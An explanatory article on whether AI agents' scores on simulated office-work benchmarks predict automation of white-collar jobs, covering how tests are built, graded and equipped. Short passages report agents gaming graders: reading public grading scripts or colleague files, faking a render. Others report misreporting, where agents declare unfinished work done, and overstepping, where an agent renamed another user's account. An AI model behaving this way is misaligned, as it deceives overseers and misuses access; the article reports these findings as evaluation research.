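# Do AI agents' success rates on simulated office tasks predict the automation of white-collar work?

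## What would it mean for a test score to predict automation?

An AI agent is an AI system that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files, a terminal and messages. For example, an agent asked to sort out this month's payroll would open the time sheets, compare them with the wage records, message a supervisor about a missing entry and save a corrected file. A chatbot that only explains how to reconcile a payroll is not an agent in this sense.

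Since late 2024, researchers have tested AI agents on office work. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) placed agents in a simulated software firm with its own websites and coworkers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test, collected assignments from professionals in 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) bought most of its projects from freelancers who had already done the work. Many people read the scores as a forecast of which office jobs AI will take over and how soon, but that reading combines several separate claims.

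### Tasks, jobs and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An agent's success rate is the share of those tasks that it completes in full. If an agent has to correct a month of time sheets and fixes nine of the ten errors, the task counts as a failure. In the updated version of their paper, Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 30.3 per cent for their best agent, which ran on Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

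Task, job and occupation are easy to mix up. The International Labour Organization's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or should perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks closely resemble one another. For example, checking time sheets is a task, everything the payroll clerk at one firm does makes up a job, and payroll clerks in general are an occupation.

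Much of the research describes occupations using O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. It has data on 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 task statements, according to O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview*.

O*NET OnLine's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* lists 21 tasks for an occupation that employed 161,100 people in 2024. Of these tasks, computing wages and deductions would fit easily into a test, but training staff on the timekeeping system and coordinating a charity campaign funded through payroll deductions would not.

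Automation means that AI does a task in place of a worker, while augmentation means that AI helps a worker do it. The same agent, with the same score, can be used for either. It automates the task if it corrects the time sheets itself and the wages go out, but it only augments the clerk's work if it flags suspicious entries for the clerk to settle.

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. A payroll clerk's work is highly exposed if AI could halve the time needed for most of it, even if the clerk's firm never buys the software. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimated exposure by simulating a worker with a chatbot, listing the steps of each task and calculating the minutes saved on each step. They estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47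 per cent of US occupations. They add that exposure does not guarantee higher productivity or displaced workers.

The last term, predictive validity, comes from personnel testing and means how well a test score forecasts the outcome it is used to forecast. A firm that gives applicants a spreadsheet exercise can count the payroll errors each new clerk makes over the following year. If the high scorers made fewer, the exercise has predictive validity for errors, though it may have none for how long clerks stay. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (National Academies, 1991), written in connection with a US military effort to link enlistment standards to job performance, describes this kind of check as conceptually straightforward if there is an adequate measure of job performance.

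Automation is harder to measure than a test score. Lee (2026) notes in *Position* that much of the data on AI use is proprietary, and that official labour statistics arrive late and include little detail on tasks.

### Five steps from a score to a job

For the payroll clerk, the argument from scores to jobs runs as follows:

1. The agent completes the test task. It corrects the time sheets of an invented firm.
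2. It can do the same task in a real firm, with that firm's records, software and staff.
3. Firms adopt the agent for the task.
4. The task then takes less human labour.
5. Employment or pay changes. Firms hire fewer payroll clerks, say, or pay them less.

Each step can fail separately. Even the test result can be misleading if the grader is careless. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update on the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety, describes a project that called for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faked the render with an image generator and delivered a malformed 3D model. A grader who looked only at the render could have passed the work.

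Work in a real firm also involves things the test left out. Patwardhan and colleagues supplied the full context of each task in the prompt and excluded any task that involves extensive tacit knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between individuals. These criteria exclude a large part of payroll work. Pay records are personal data, clerks use commercial payroll programs, and 83 per cent of respondents in the O*NET entry reported daily face-to-face discussions.

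Firms may also leave a capable agent unused. Lee lists costs, data availability, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance among the factors that decide whether capability leads to use. Wan and colleagues compared their estimates with published figures on the use of Anthropic's AI system, Claude, and found low use for 79 per cent of the tasks on which they expected substantial time savings. Those figures cover only Claude, so people may be using other AI systems for some of these tasks. Price matters too. The Center for AI Safety set a limit of $150 per project for Anthropic's Fable 5, the best performer on the Remote Labor Index, while the median project had cost $200 when done by a human.

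A firm can adopt an agent without saving much labour. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that frontier models complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but that figure covers only computing time and usage fees, not human oversight, repeated attempts or the work of fitting the output into a firm's processes. In the O*NET entry for payroll clerks, 91 per cent of respondents called exactness extremely important, so somebody will probably check the agent's time sheets. If the check takes forty minutes and the task used to take an hour, the firm saves only twenty minutes of work.

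The firm may respond to the saved time by cutting a job, or the clerk may use it to get through the backlog. Economic models of tasks and jobs predict different outcomes.

In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 30 of 100 equally long tasks in a test. It could do 20 of those in a real firm, firms adopt it for 10 of those 20, and human time on those 10 falls by half. Total labour on the 100 tasks then falls by 5 per cent, before any change in employment.

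Test scores can also lead us to underestimate the effects of AI on jobs. Lee argues that AI's most important effects may come from reorganised workflows, with duties moved between people and machines, and that such changes can shift the demand for labour even while headline capabilities look stable. Managers may also cut staff because they expect agents to improve. In both cases, jobs change without going through the five steps in order, and a test score would be of little use in predicting the change.

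### Level, order of occupations, order of models

"Scores predict automation" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The boldest prediction treats the score as the share of work an agent can take over, so that an agent scoring 30 per cent can take over 30 per cent of the work. The share of an occupation's work that an agent can do is the sum of *w* × *p* over all the occupation's tasks, where *w* is the share of working time a task takes up and *p* is the share of that task the agent can do unaided. A success rate is a plain average over the test tasks. The two figures agree if the designers chose tasks in proportion to working time and if success in the test carries over to the firm. Otherwise they agree only by luck. Suppose an agent completes three of ten payroll tasks. Those three might fill six hours of a clerk's forty-hour week,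 or twenty-four. The score is 30 per cent either way, but the share of the work is 15 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second.

Testing the level prediction requires time records from firms that already use the agent wherever it works. If the prediction is right, human hours on the work in question should have fallen by about 30 per cent, with output and quality unchanged. If hours settled at 5 or 60 per cent below the old figure, the prediction would be wrong. Records from firms that have not adopted the agent cannot test the prediction, because it is about what the agent can take over.

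The simplest level prediction, that a test score equals the share of digital work that can be automated, cannot hold for every test. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, compared the top scores on three tests in February 2026. The best result was 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, 30 per cent on APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 74 per cent on GDPval. The scores could differ because each test covers its own kind of work, but each score would then apply only to that kind. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the Remote Labor Index. They left out projects that require teamwork or interaction with a client, and they note that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than humans on work they did not test.

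A weaker prediction is that the occupations in which agents score well will be affected first. If an agent completes 60 per cent of payroll tasks and 20 per cent of a personnel manager's, the true shares might be 12 and 4 per cent, and the order would still be right. The prediction would be confirmed if, across many occupations, hours, vacancies or pay fell earlier or further where agents score high than in otherwise similar occupations where they score low. Finding no such pattern, or the reverse, after agents had come into wide use would count against it.

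A decline in one occupation is weak evidence that test scores predict automation. The official US projection already shows the number of payroll clerks falling between 2024 and 2034, so any actual decline would have to be compared with that trend. Ranking occupations by test score also requires enough tasks for each occupation, and the GDPval subset that human experts graded has only five.

The remaining prediction is that better-ranked or newer models have larger effects. A clean test would be a firm moving the same tasks to a higher-scoring model. If the firm then gets more finished work, or its staff spend less time on corrections, the prediction holds for that firm. The prediction would fail if a large gap in scores repeatedly made no difference.

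Growth in effects as new models come out is much weaker evidence, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) helps to explain why. Zhu analysed a public leaderboard of twelve benchmarks, including four "economic" tests, such as GDPval, meant to represent paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve, a single common factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks share. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. The economic tests did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

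A higher score on an office test therefore largely reflects a newer and generally stronger model. Adoption and the state of the economy also change over time, so comparing models of the same age is more informative. Zhu's analysis uses only leaderboard data and does not establish whether any of these scores predict performance on real professional work.

Test scores can rank AI models correctly even when the scores themselves are badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety found this when it built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent, and it overrated another new model, Opus 4.8, by more than a factor of two. Yet its ranking of the models closely matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

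### Who draws the inference, and how strongly

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that developed the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI, makes the strongest claim about what a score shows. The index's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. The best rate rose from 2.5 per cent at the launch in October 2025 to 15.8 per cent in mid-2026. The Center says this trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing".

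The rise is real progress on the projects, though part of it may come from the stronger software and larger budgets that the Center gave the newer models. It measures the speed of automation only if clients hand over work as soon as an agent can do it and the projects represent remote work in general. The projects come from 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork.

Others have put it more loosely. Scale AI introduced the index to help answer whether AI can "actually automate jobs". The Decoder, a technology news site, turned the 15.8 per cent into a headline about 16 per cent of freelance jobs, a plain statement of the level prediction. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) sets the index next to more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. It acknowledges that the dashboard leaves out jobs that AI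 creates and workers who find new ones. The comparison does not connect the cuts to the kinds of projects on which agents improved.

Brand and Burnham expect agents that improve on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice, mostly as assistants for isolated tasks. But they think even very high scores would not imply end-to-end automation of digital professions, because the test tasks are too well defined and self-contained. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do.

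Xu and colleagues warn against concluding from their benchmark alone that any job is in danger of full automation, because the benchmark doesn't cover all the tasks of any occupation. OpenAI likewise says that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down.

Patwardhan and colleagues nevertheless give a good reason to look at scores. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so adoption and growth figures show a technology's effects late, whereas a capability test can be run before most firms have adopted the technology. Scores are therefore early evidence about the first of the five steps. Whether they are also early evidence about the last step depends on what happens in the steps between.

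## How does a simulated company test an agent?

TheAgentCompany tests an AI agent by having it work as an employee of a fictional software company. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, first posted the benchmark in December 2024 and later added results for newer models. Many agent tests at the time covered a single kind of work, such as fixing code. TheAgentCompany also has tasks in human resources, finance and administration, and in many of them the agent has to get information from coworkers.

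### The firm, its software and its staff

The simulated company develops databases, search engines and AI software. Its internal websites run on four open-source programs. GitLab holds the code and technical documentation, ownCloud stores shared files and office documents, Plane holds project plans, and RocketChat carries the staff's messages. Xu and colleagues filled these programs with data from real software projects and material they prepared themselves. The agent has its own computer with a browser, a code editor and a terminal. The researchers can reset the whole environment after each task so every agent starts from the same position.

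The agent has 17 colleagues, each with a name, an age, a role and a list of responsibilities. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, writes their replies. In one task the agent had to arrange a meeting between two employees, one free on Wednesday and Thursday and the other only on Thursday. It asked both when they were free, proposed Thursday at 10:30 and got both to confirm. In another task it collected equipment requests, found that they exceeded the department's budget and negotiated them down.

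The simulated colleagues sometimes malfunction. Xu and colleagues examined an early version of the 41 tasks that involved them, found a problem in only one run, and fixed it. But Mak, Suresh and colleagues had to repair several defects before rerunning the benchmark for *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon. The simulated colleagues missed messages, ended conversations while the agent was still waiting for a reply, and carried memories over from one task to the next. Some agents in the original runs may therefore have failed because nobody answered them. The choice of model behind the simulated colleagues may matter less. Changing it made no significant difference to agents' scores in *CoworkerBench* (2026), a later simulated workplace.

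### Where the 175 tasks came from

Xu and colleagues searched O*NET for occupations that employ many people. They multiplied the number of workers in each by the median pay to estimate the total value of the work. General and operations managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers had high totals. The team then dropped nursing and other occupations with a lot of physical work, and chose a software company as the setting, where several of the remaining kinds of work occur together.

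The employment and pay data guided only this choice of categories. To create the tasks, the team drew on O*NET's task lists, its members' experience and brainstorming with language models, favouring concrete tasks with clear criteria for success. Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours on the work over two months, or roughly 17 hours per task. Two senior HR and administrative professionals helped with the 56 tasks in administration, HR and finance. The team required proof for every task that a correct solution earns full marks.

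Software engineering accounts for 69 of the 175 tasks and finance for 12. The success rate counts each task equally, so it depends far more on software tasks than on finance tasks.

### From an instruction to a score

One finance task concerns Form 6765, on which US companies claim a tax credit for research spending. The agent has to complete one section of the form, as follows:

1. Take the figures from the company's accounts on ownCloud and from a file of research wages on its own computer.
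2. Consult the official instructions for the form.
3. Ask the finance director, David Wong, about ambiguous questions over RocketChat.
4. Save the completed form under a given file name.

The benchmark awards points at checkpoints, which are intermediate results that a program checks. This task has two. The agent earns five points if it answers all 16 questions in the section correctly, and three if it contacts Wong about two ambiguous ones. Two formulas turn the points into scores:

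- Full completion = 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint, and 0 otherwise.
- Partial score = 0.5 × (points won ÷ points possible) + 0.5 × full completion.

An agent that fills in the form correctly but never writes to Wong earns five of the eight points. Its partial score is 0.5 × 5/8, or 0.31, and the task counts as a failure. An agent that asks Wong but then enters a wrong figure gets 0.19, assuming the program gives no credit for a partly correct form. An agent that passes both checkpoints gets 1. The formula keeps every failed task at or below 0.5.

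Longer tasks have more checkpoints. In a project management example, the agent had to move unfinished work to the next planning period, notify the people responsible, measure how much of the code the firm's tests cover, share a report and revise it after feedback. It did the first two steps, got halfway through the third and stopped. That earned four of eight points and a partial score of 0.25.

The best agent in the paper, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a success rate of 30.3 per cent and an average partial score of 39.3 per cent. From these two figures we can work out how far it got on the tasks it failed. If *s* is the success rate and *f* is the average share of points won on failed tasks, then:

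average partial score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.5 × *f*

The score is 0.393 and *s* is 0.303, so *f* is 0.090 ÷ 0.3485, or about 0.26. The agent earned about 26 per cent of the points on the tasks it failed.

The designers set the points by how much each checkpoint matters to the task and did not measure how long each takes a person, so a score of 26 per cent does not mean that 26 per cent of the labour was saved. Contacting Wong is worth three of eight points, but a message to him takes a few minutes and the form may take an afternoon. A half-finished form can also create work if somebody has to find out which parts are right.

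Most checks are simple programs that test, for example, whether a file exists and contains the right values. In 51 tasks, a language model can also judge the agent's work, usually after a keyword search. Xu and colleagues argue that this is reliable because the judgements are simple and several people tested the checks.

Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, a 2026 adaptation in a UK government collection of AI tests, reports that many of the original grading programs have problems. Some fail correct answers over small formatting differences. Others require results that the instructions never mentioned, or grade very strictly. These faults make agents look worse than they are, but Inspect Evals does not estimate how much they lower the overall success rate.

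### Results by department

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 53 of the 175 tasks. The table breaks down its results by department, using figures from the appendix to the paper by Xu and colleagues. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The interval is the range of underlying success rates consistent with the result, if we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones.

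| Department | Tasks | Completed | Success rate | Partial score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 11 | 39% | 53% | 24–58% |
| Software engineering | 69 | 26 | 38% | 45% | 27–49% |
| Human resources | 29 | 10 | 34% | 45% | 20–53% |
| Data science | 14 | 2 | 14% | 20% | 4–40% |
| Administration | 15 | 2 | 13% | 19% | 4–38% |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 13% | 20% | 2–47% |
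| Finance | 12 | 1 | 8% | 22% | 1–35% |

Success rates were highest in software and project management and lowest in finance, administration and data science, but the intervals are very wide. One more success in finance would have doubled the rate there to 17 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the second-best model in the paper, completed none of the 12 finance tasks, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed one. A difference of one task doesn't show that the older model is better at finance.

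Larger groups give a clearer result. Gemini completed 5 of the 41 tasks (12 per cent) in finance, administration and data science, and 47 of the 126 (37 per cent) in software, project management and HR. The intervals, 5 to 26 and 29 to 46 per cent, do not overlap. Choosing the groups after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but both Claude models show a similar gap. The benchmark can therefore separate strong areas from weak ones, but not rank finance against administration.

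The mix of tasks also affects the overall success rate. If all seven categories counted equally, Gemini's would fall from 30 to 23 per cent.

### Why did the clerical tasks go badly?

Xu and colleagues point out that many of the administrative and financial tasks, such as filling in spreadsheets, collecting information from several colleagues or reading scanned documents, are conceptually easier for people than software engineering. They hypothesize that AI developers have concentrated on coding because prominent benchmarks measure it and public training data for it is abundant. Administrative and financial records mostly stay inside companies, so models have had less chance to learn from them.

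The results support this only in part. Gemini did about as well in HR as in software, even though firms also keep their HR records private. The office software may have been a larger obstacle. Gemini completed 24 of the 71 tasks that require GitLab, but only 9 of the 70 that require ownCloud, which holds the spreadsheets and forms. The published results do not show whether a low score in finance means that the agent does not understand finance or that it cannot operate the program that holds the finance files.

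Gemini completed 29 per cent of the tasks that require talking to colleagues on RocketChat, close to its overall rate. These conversations seem to have been less of a problem for it than the authors suggest when they write that most models struggle with RocketChat. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse on these tasks, completing 5 per cent of them against 9 per cent overall.

Some failures had nothing to do with professional skill. In ownCloud, agents had to close a welcome pop-up before they could reach the files. The study's main agents, which read web pages as text, got stuck because they failed to click the "x". OWL RolePlay, another agent system in the study, worked from images of the page. It had less trouble with the pop-up but clicked the wrong things more often.

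Other failures were social. In one task an agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi and said that she was on the frontend team. The agent never contacted her and treated the task as finished. (Alex was wrong about Chen, incidentally. The company's staff list has her as the HR manager.)

In one case, an agent could not find the person it was supposed to question on RocketChat, so it renamed another user to the name it was looking for. In a real office, this would have put the wrong name on a colleague's account without getting the answer, because that colleague still would not have known it. Renaming a user could also mislead a grading program that checked only the name on the message.

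### What the authors say the test leaves out

TheAgentCompany lists several limits of its tasks. They are fairly straightforward because programs have to be able to grade them. They exclude creative work, such as designing a system or thinking of a new product, and most have instructions that state a clear goal. The researchers also devised the tasks largely by introspection, so they may differ from what people in companies do.

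There is no human baseline either. People tried every task to make sure it was possible, but the team did not record how well or how fast they worked. A single task can take from ten minutes to several hours, and recruiting enough people with the right background would have cost too much. We therefore cannot say how far a 30 per cent success rate falls below a human employee's. People would probably not score 100 per cent, since some administrative and HR tasks contain deliberate traps that could catch them too.

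The benchmark covers only some of each occupation's tasks, and for this separate reason the authors warn against inferring that a job is at risk. They think the benchmark can help show which tasks within a job AI might speed up or take over, and they leave further analysis to labour specialists.

### Later runs

The scores from 2024 and 2025 are out of date. Several teams have since tested newer models on the benchmark, usually with a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions.

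*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended OpenHands, the harness behind most of the original results, so that the agent could see web pages and read more types of file. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) replaced the browser with specific tools, such as one for sending a direct message, and adapted the tasks to match. Mak and colleagues compared a fixed list of 60 such tools with a shell, a command line through which the agent can run any program.

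| Run | Model | Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, first version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Text browser, terminal | 24.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, updated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text browser, terminal | 30.3% |
| Soni and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Visual browser, terminal, file reader | 33.1% |
| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | Text browser, terminal | 31.4% |
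| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | The right tools for each task | 48.0% |
| Mak and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed list of tools only | 24.1% |
| Mak and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Shell only | 50.6% |

The best published success rate has roughly doubled since December 2024, to 50.6 per cent in September 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 43 to 58 per cent. GPT-5.5 reached 47.7 per cent with the same shell. No one appears to have published a run with a newer model, so the best current agents may well do better.

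It is hard to say how much of the rise comes from better models. On the same tasks and with the same colleagues, Opus 4.8 more than doubled its success rate when it got a shell instead of a fixed list of tools. Opus 4.1, an older model, had already completed 48 per cent of tasks when the researchers gave it exactly the tools each task needed, and 39 per cent when it had to search for them among more than 18,000. A success rate on TheAgentCompany therefore depends on the tools as well as the model, and it can understate what the model could do with better tools.

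While preparing their study, Mak and colleagues saw agents cheat by taking answers from the benchmark's public grading programs or by reading the files that describe the simulated colleagues instead of asking the colleagues. The researchers blocked access to the programs and encrypted the files before the final runs. Scores from runs without such barriers may be too high. Models from after 2024 may also have seen the tasks in training, because the tasks are public too.

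Even with the shell, agents failed about half of the tasks, most often because they declared the work complete without checking it. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues added 17 tasks on harder software, Microsoft's cloud platform Azure. GPT-5 completed nine of the ten simple tasks, such as deleting a resource, but only one of the seven that resembled real maintenance work, such as repairing a broken application. In one Azure task, it mistakenly deleted a virtual machine and could not undo the deletion.

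The lower scores in the table may be the relevant ones for a firm, because an agent with a shell can run any command, including harmful ones. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell only where the firm can isolate what the agent does. Where security rules require an approved list of tools, they suggest letting the agent write small programs that call only those tools. Opus 4.8 completed 29.9 per cent of the tasks this way and GPT-5.5 24.1 per cent.

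## Why do agents score so differently from one office test to another?

In the latest results, the best AI agents score 98 per cent on one test of office work and 16 per cent on another. Both figures date from the second half of 2026, so the age of the models can't explain much of the gap. Most of it comes from how researchers choose the tasks, grade the results and equip the agents.

### Six tests and their latest scores

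In a GDPval task, the AI has to produce a document that a professional might hand to a manager or client, such as a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. OpenAI chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score, called the win-or-tie rate, is the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's output at least as good as the expert's. The best rate was 47.6 per cent when Patwardhan and colleagues published the test in September 2025. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, according to Brand and Burnham.

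The data company Mercor based APEX-Agents on the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, professionals spent five to ten days creating the files for each of 33 fictional projects, then wrote 480 tasks that use those files. In one task, the agent has to work out whether a data breach exposed personal data as European law defines it. A language model grades each answer against a list of criteria. Mercor released a revised version with 240 tasks in September 2026. Mercor's page of current results, *APEX Benchmarks*, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the revised version, with 84.2 per cent.

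Agents' Last Exam, a University of California, Berkeley project, tests agents on tasks from 55 industries, such as calculating legal fees from a billing register and laying out a circuit board. More than 250 professionals supplied the first version's 1,490 tasks, which would take a person hours to weeks. The best agent completed 26.2 per cent of them, according to the trade-press article *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (PYMNTS, 2026). Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9 per cent, on a newer set of 122 tasks.

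SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx in November 2026. The test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where the firm expects advanced AI to earn the most money. The fields include law and finance but also chip design and cybersecurity, so only part of GDPx is office work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a best score of 12 per cent at launch. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 per cent, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

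The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, many of them in design, video, audio and architecture. The best automation rate was 2.5 per cent at launch. Anthropic's Fable 5 now has the highest rate, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported as 16.1 per cent in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's page now lists it as 15.8 per cent.

The highest score comes from a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Three models average 98 per cent over 52 tasks (*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, 2026). The agent edits files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. It sees only screenshots and acts only through clicks and keystrokes. A program then checks the saved files item by item.

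| Test | Source of the tasks | Human time per task | Grader | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser office tasks | Artificial Analysis | — | Program, with partial credit | 98% | December 2026 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | About 2 hours (first version) | Language model with a list of criteria | 84.2% | November 2026 |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts, in blind comparisons | 74% | February 2026 |
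| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Professionals in 55 industries | Hours to weeks | Program | 45.9% | November 2026 |
| GDPx | 14 specialist data companies | — | Pass or fail in finance and law | 19.3% | November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' past projects | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 | Human evaluators | 15.8% | July 2026 |

The GDPval figure is the oldest in the table. In a more recent run by Mercor, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 88.3 per cent on the public GDPval tasks, but OpenAI's expert graders might have judged the same work differently.

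Scores differ widely between tests even when the model is the same. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 86 per cent on the public GDPval tasks in Mercor's run, 82 per cent on APEX-Agents, 40 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 7 per cent on the launch leaderboard of SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*.

Even within a single field, tests give very different estimates of how much work an agent can do. In law, Argon completed 46 per cent of the tasks on a test by Snorkel AI and scored 27 per cent on one by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. Nearly every model scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx at launch. In finance, the best agents score 71.5 per cent on Mercor's accounting test, 25 per cent on Snorkel AI's finance test and 16 per cent on a test of building financial models in spreadsheets. Nearly every model also failed the finance tasks in GDPx at first.

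### Choosing tasks that models fail

A benchmark is of little use for comparing models if they all score 95 per cent, so designers look for tasks that current models fail. Kan and colleagues wanted GDPx to leave room for better models to stand out, and they discuss what it takes to write a finance or cybersecurity task that models solve less than 20 per cent of the time. Low scores on GDPx are therefore partly a result of its design.

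Suppose a finance department has 1,000 tasks and an agent can do 800 of them. A designer who wants a hard test keeps only the other 200. The agent scores zero on that test, although it can do 80 per cent of the department's tasks. The test may still be excellent for comparing next year's models.

Selection can be less drastic. APEX-Agents used language models to make some tasks harder during review, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how much less like ordinary work this made them.

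Artificial Analysis also tried making its browser tasks harder until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and adding more of the steps where agents had made mistakes. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the best models on browser use, so the firm published its findings instead and called this kind of work solved. A team with a different aim might have dropped most of these tasks and published a low score on the rest.

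Simplifying tasks raises scores. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) used simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's accounting test, and Anthropic's Opus 5 got full marks in all 20 attempts. The best model on the full test scores 71.5 per cent.

Agents can score differently even on a close imitation of an existing test. Mercor wrote 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval. Opus 5.5 scored 75.8 per cent on them, 12.5 points lower than on the public GDPval tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 9.5 points lower. The new tasks may be harder. The public tasks may also have been in the models' training data, since OpenAI released them more than a year earlier.

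### Length and medium

Of the tests in the table, the Remote Labor Index has the projects that take people the longest on average, and agents score lowest on it. Brand and Burnham give length as one reason for the low scores. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

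The finding matters for a popular measure of AI progress called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. Using this measure relies on the assumption that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. The Center reports that this assumption has held in areas such as coding but fits the freelance projects poorly. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

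This result rests on few successes. A rate of 15.8 per cent on 240 projects means 38 completed projects, and the two other models in the July update completed 20 and 15. With so few successes split among several length groups, a moderate decline in success on longer projects could go unnoticed. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that length is the main reason for the low scores. The average project length is also misleading, because a few very long projects pull it up. Half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less, not much more than the seven hours of an average GDPval task.

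The medium of the work is a better explanation. GDPval mostly requires documents, spreadsheets and slides, and about 90 per cent of the answers in the first version of APEX-Agents are plain text. One of the public freelance projects requires a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, which took a professional 60 hours. Another requires an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain", which took 30 hours. Much of that time goes into small details that a client can see or hear. Agents are weaker at this work than at writing, and a single noticeable flaw can make the piece unusable.

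Task length still matters when a long task has many steps that depend on one another. The hardest tier of the first Agents' Last Exam requires an agent to keep track of a long piece of work and get every part right. The average pass rate on that tier was 2.6 per cent, PYMNTS reports. The best system's rate was 8.6 per cent.

### How much the agent is told

When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context that GDPval prompts normally supply, scores fell. In APEX-Agents, the necessary information is somewhere in the project files, along with duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other clients.

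The first version of APEX-Agents sometimes left out a detail the agent needed, such as whether a valuation should use the mean or the median. Mercor later added the missing details to emails, spreadsheets and documents (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, 2026). Scores rose overall, although the models had not changed.

The agent now has to look for those details, and models differ widely in how often they do. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's communications in 93 per cent of its runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so in only about 15 per cent. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate on the same tasks was almost 30 points higher. A low score on such a test may therefore mean that the agent did not check the messages, rather than that it cannot value a company. An employer could fix the failure to search with a better instruction,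 although Mercor had already told the agents that the files and messages might contain useful context.

### What counts as good enough

Gemini 4 Carbon has two scores on Agents' Last Exam, both for the same files. It completed 45.9 per cent of the tasks in full, but its average score with partial credit is 77.4 per cent. It therefore earned an average of about 58 per cent of the credit on the tasks it failed ((77.4 − 45.9) ÷ (100 − 45.9)). The lower score is more relevant to a firm that needs a finished product, but the higher one may be more relevant to a firm whose staff will complete a draft.

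The 98 per cent on the browser test is an average that includes partial credit, so it is not directly comparable with the success rates in the table. The lost points can matter in practice. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

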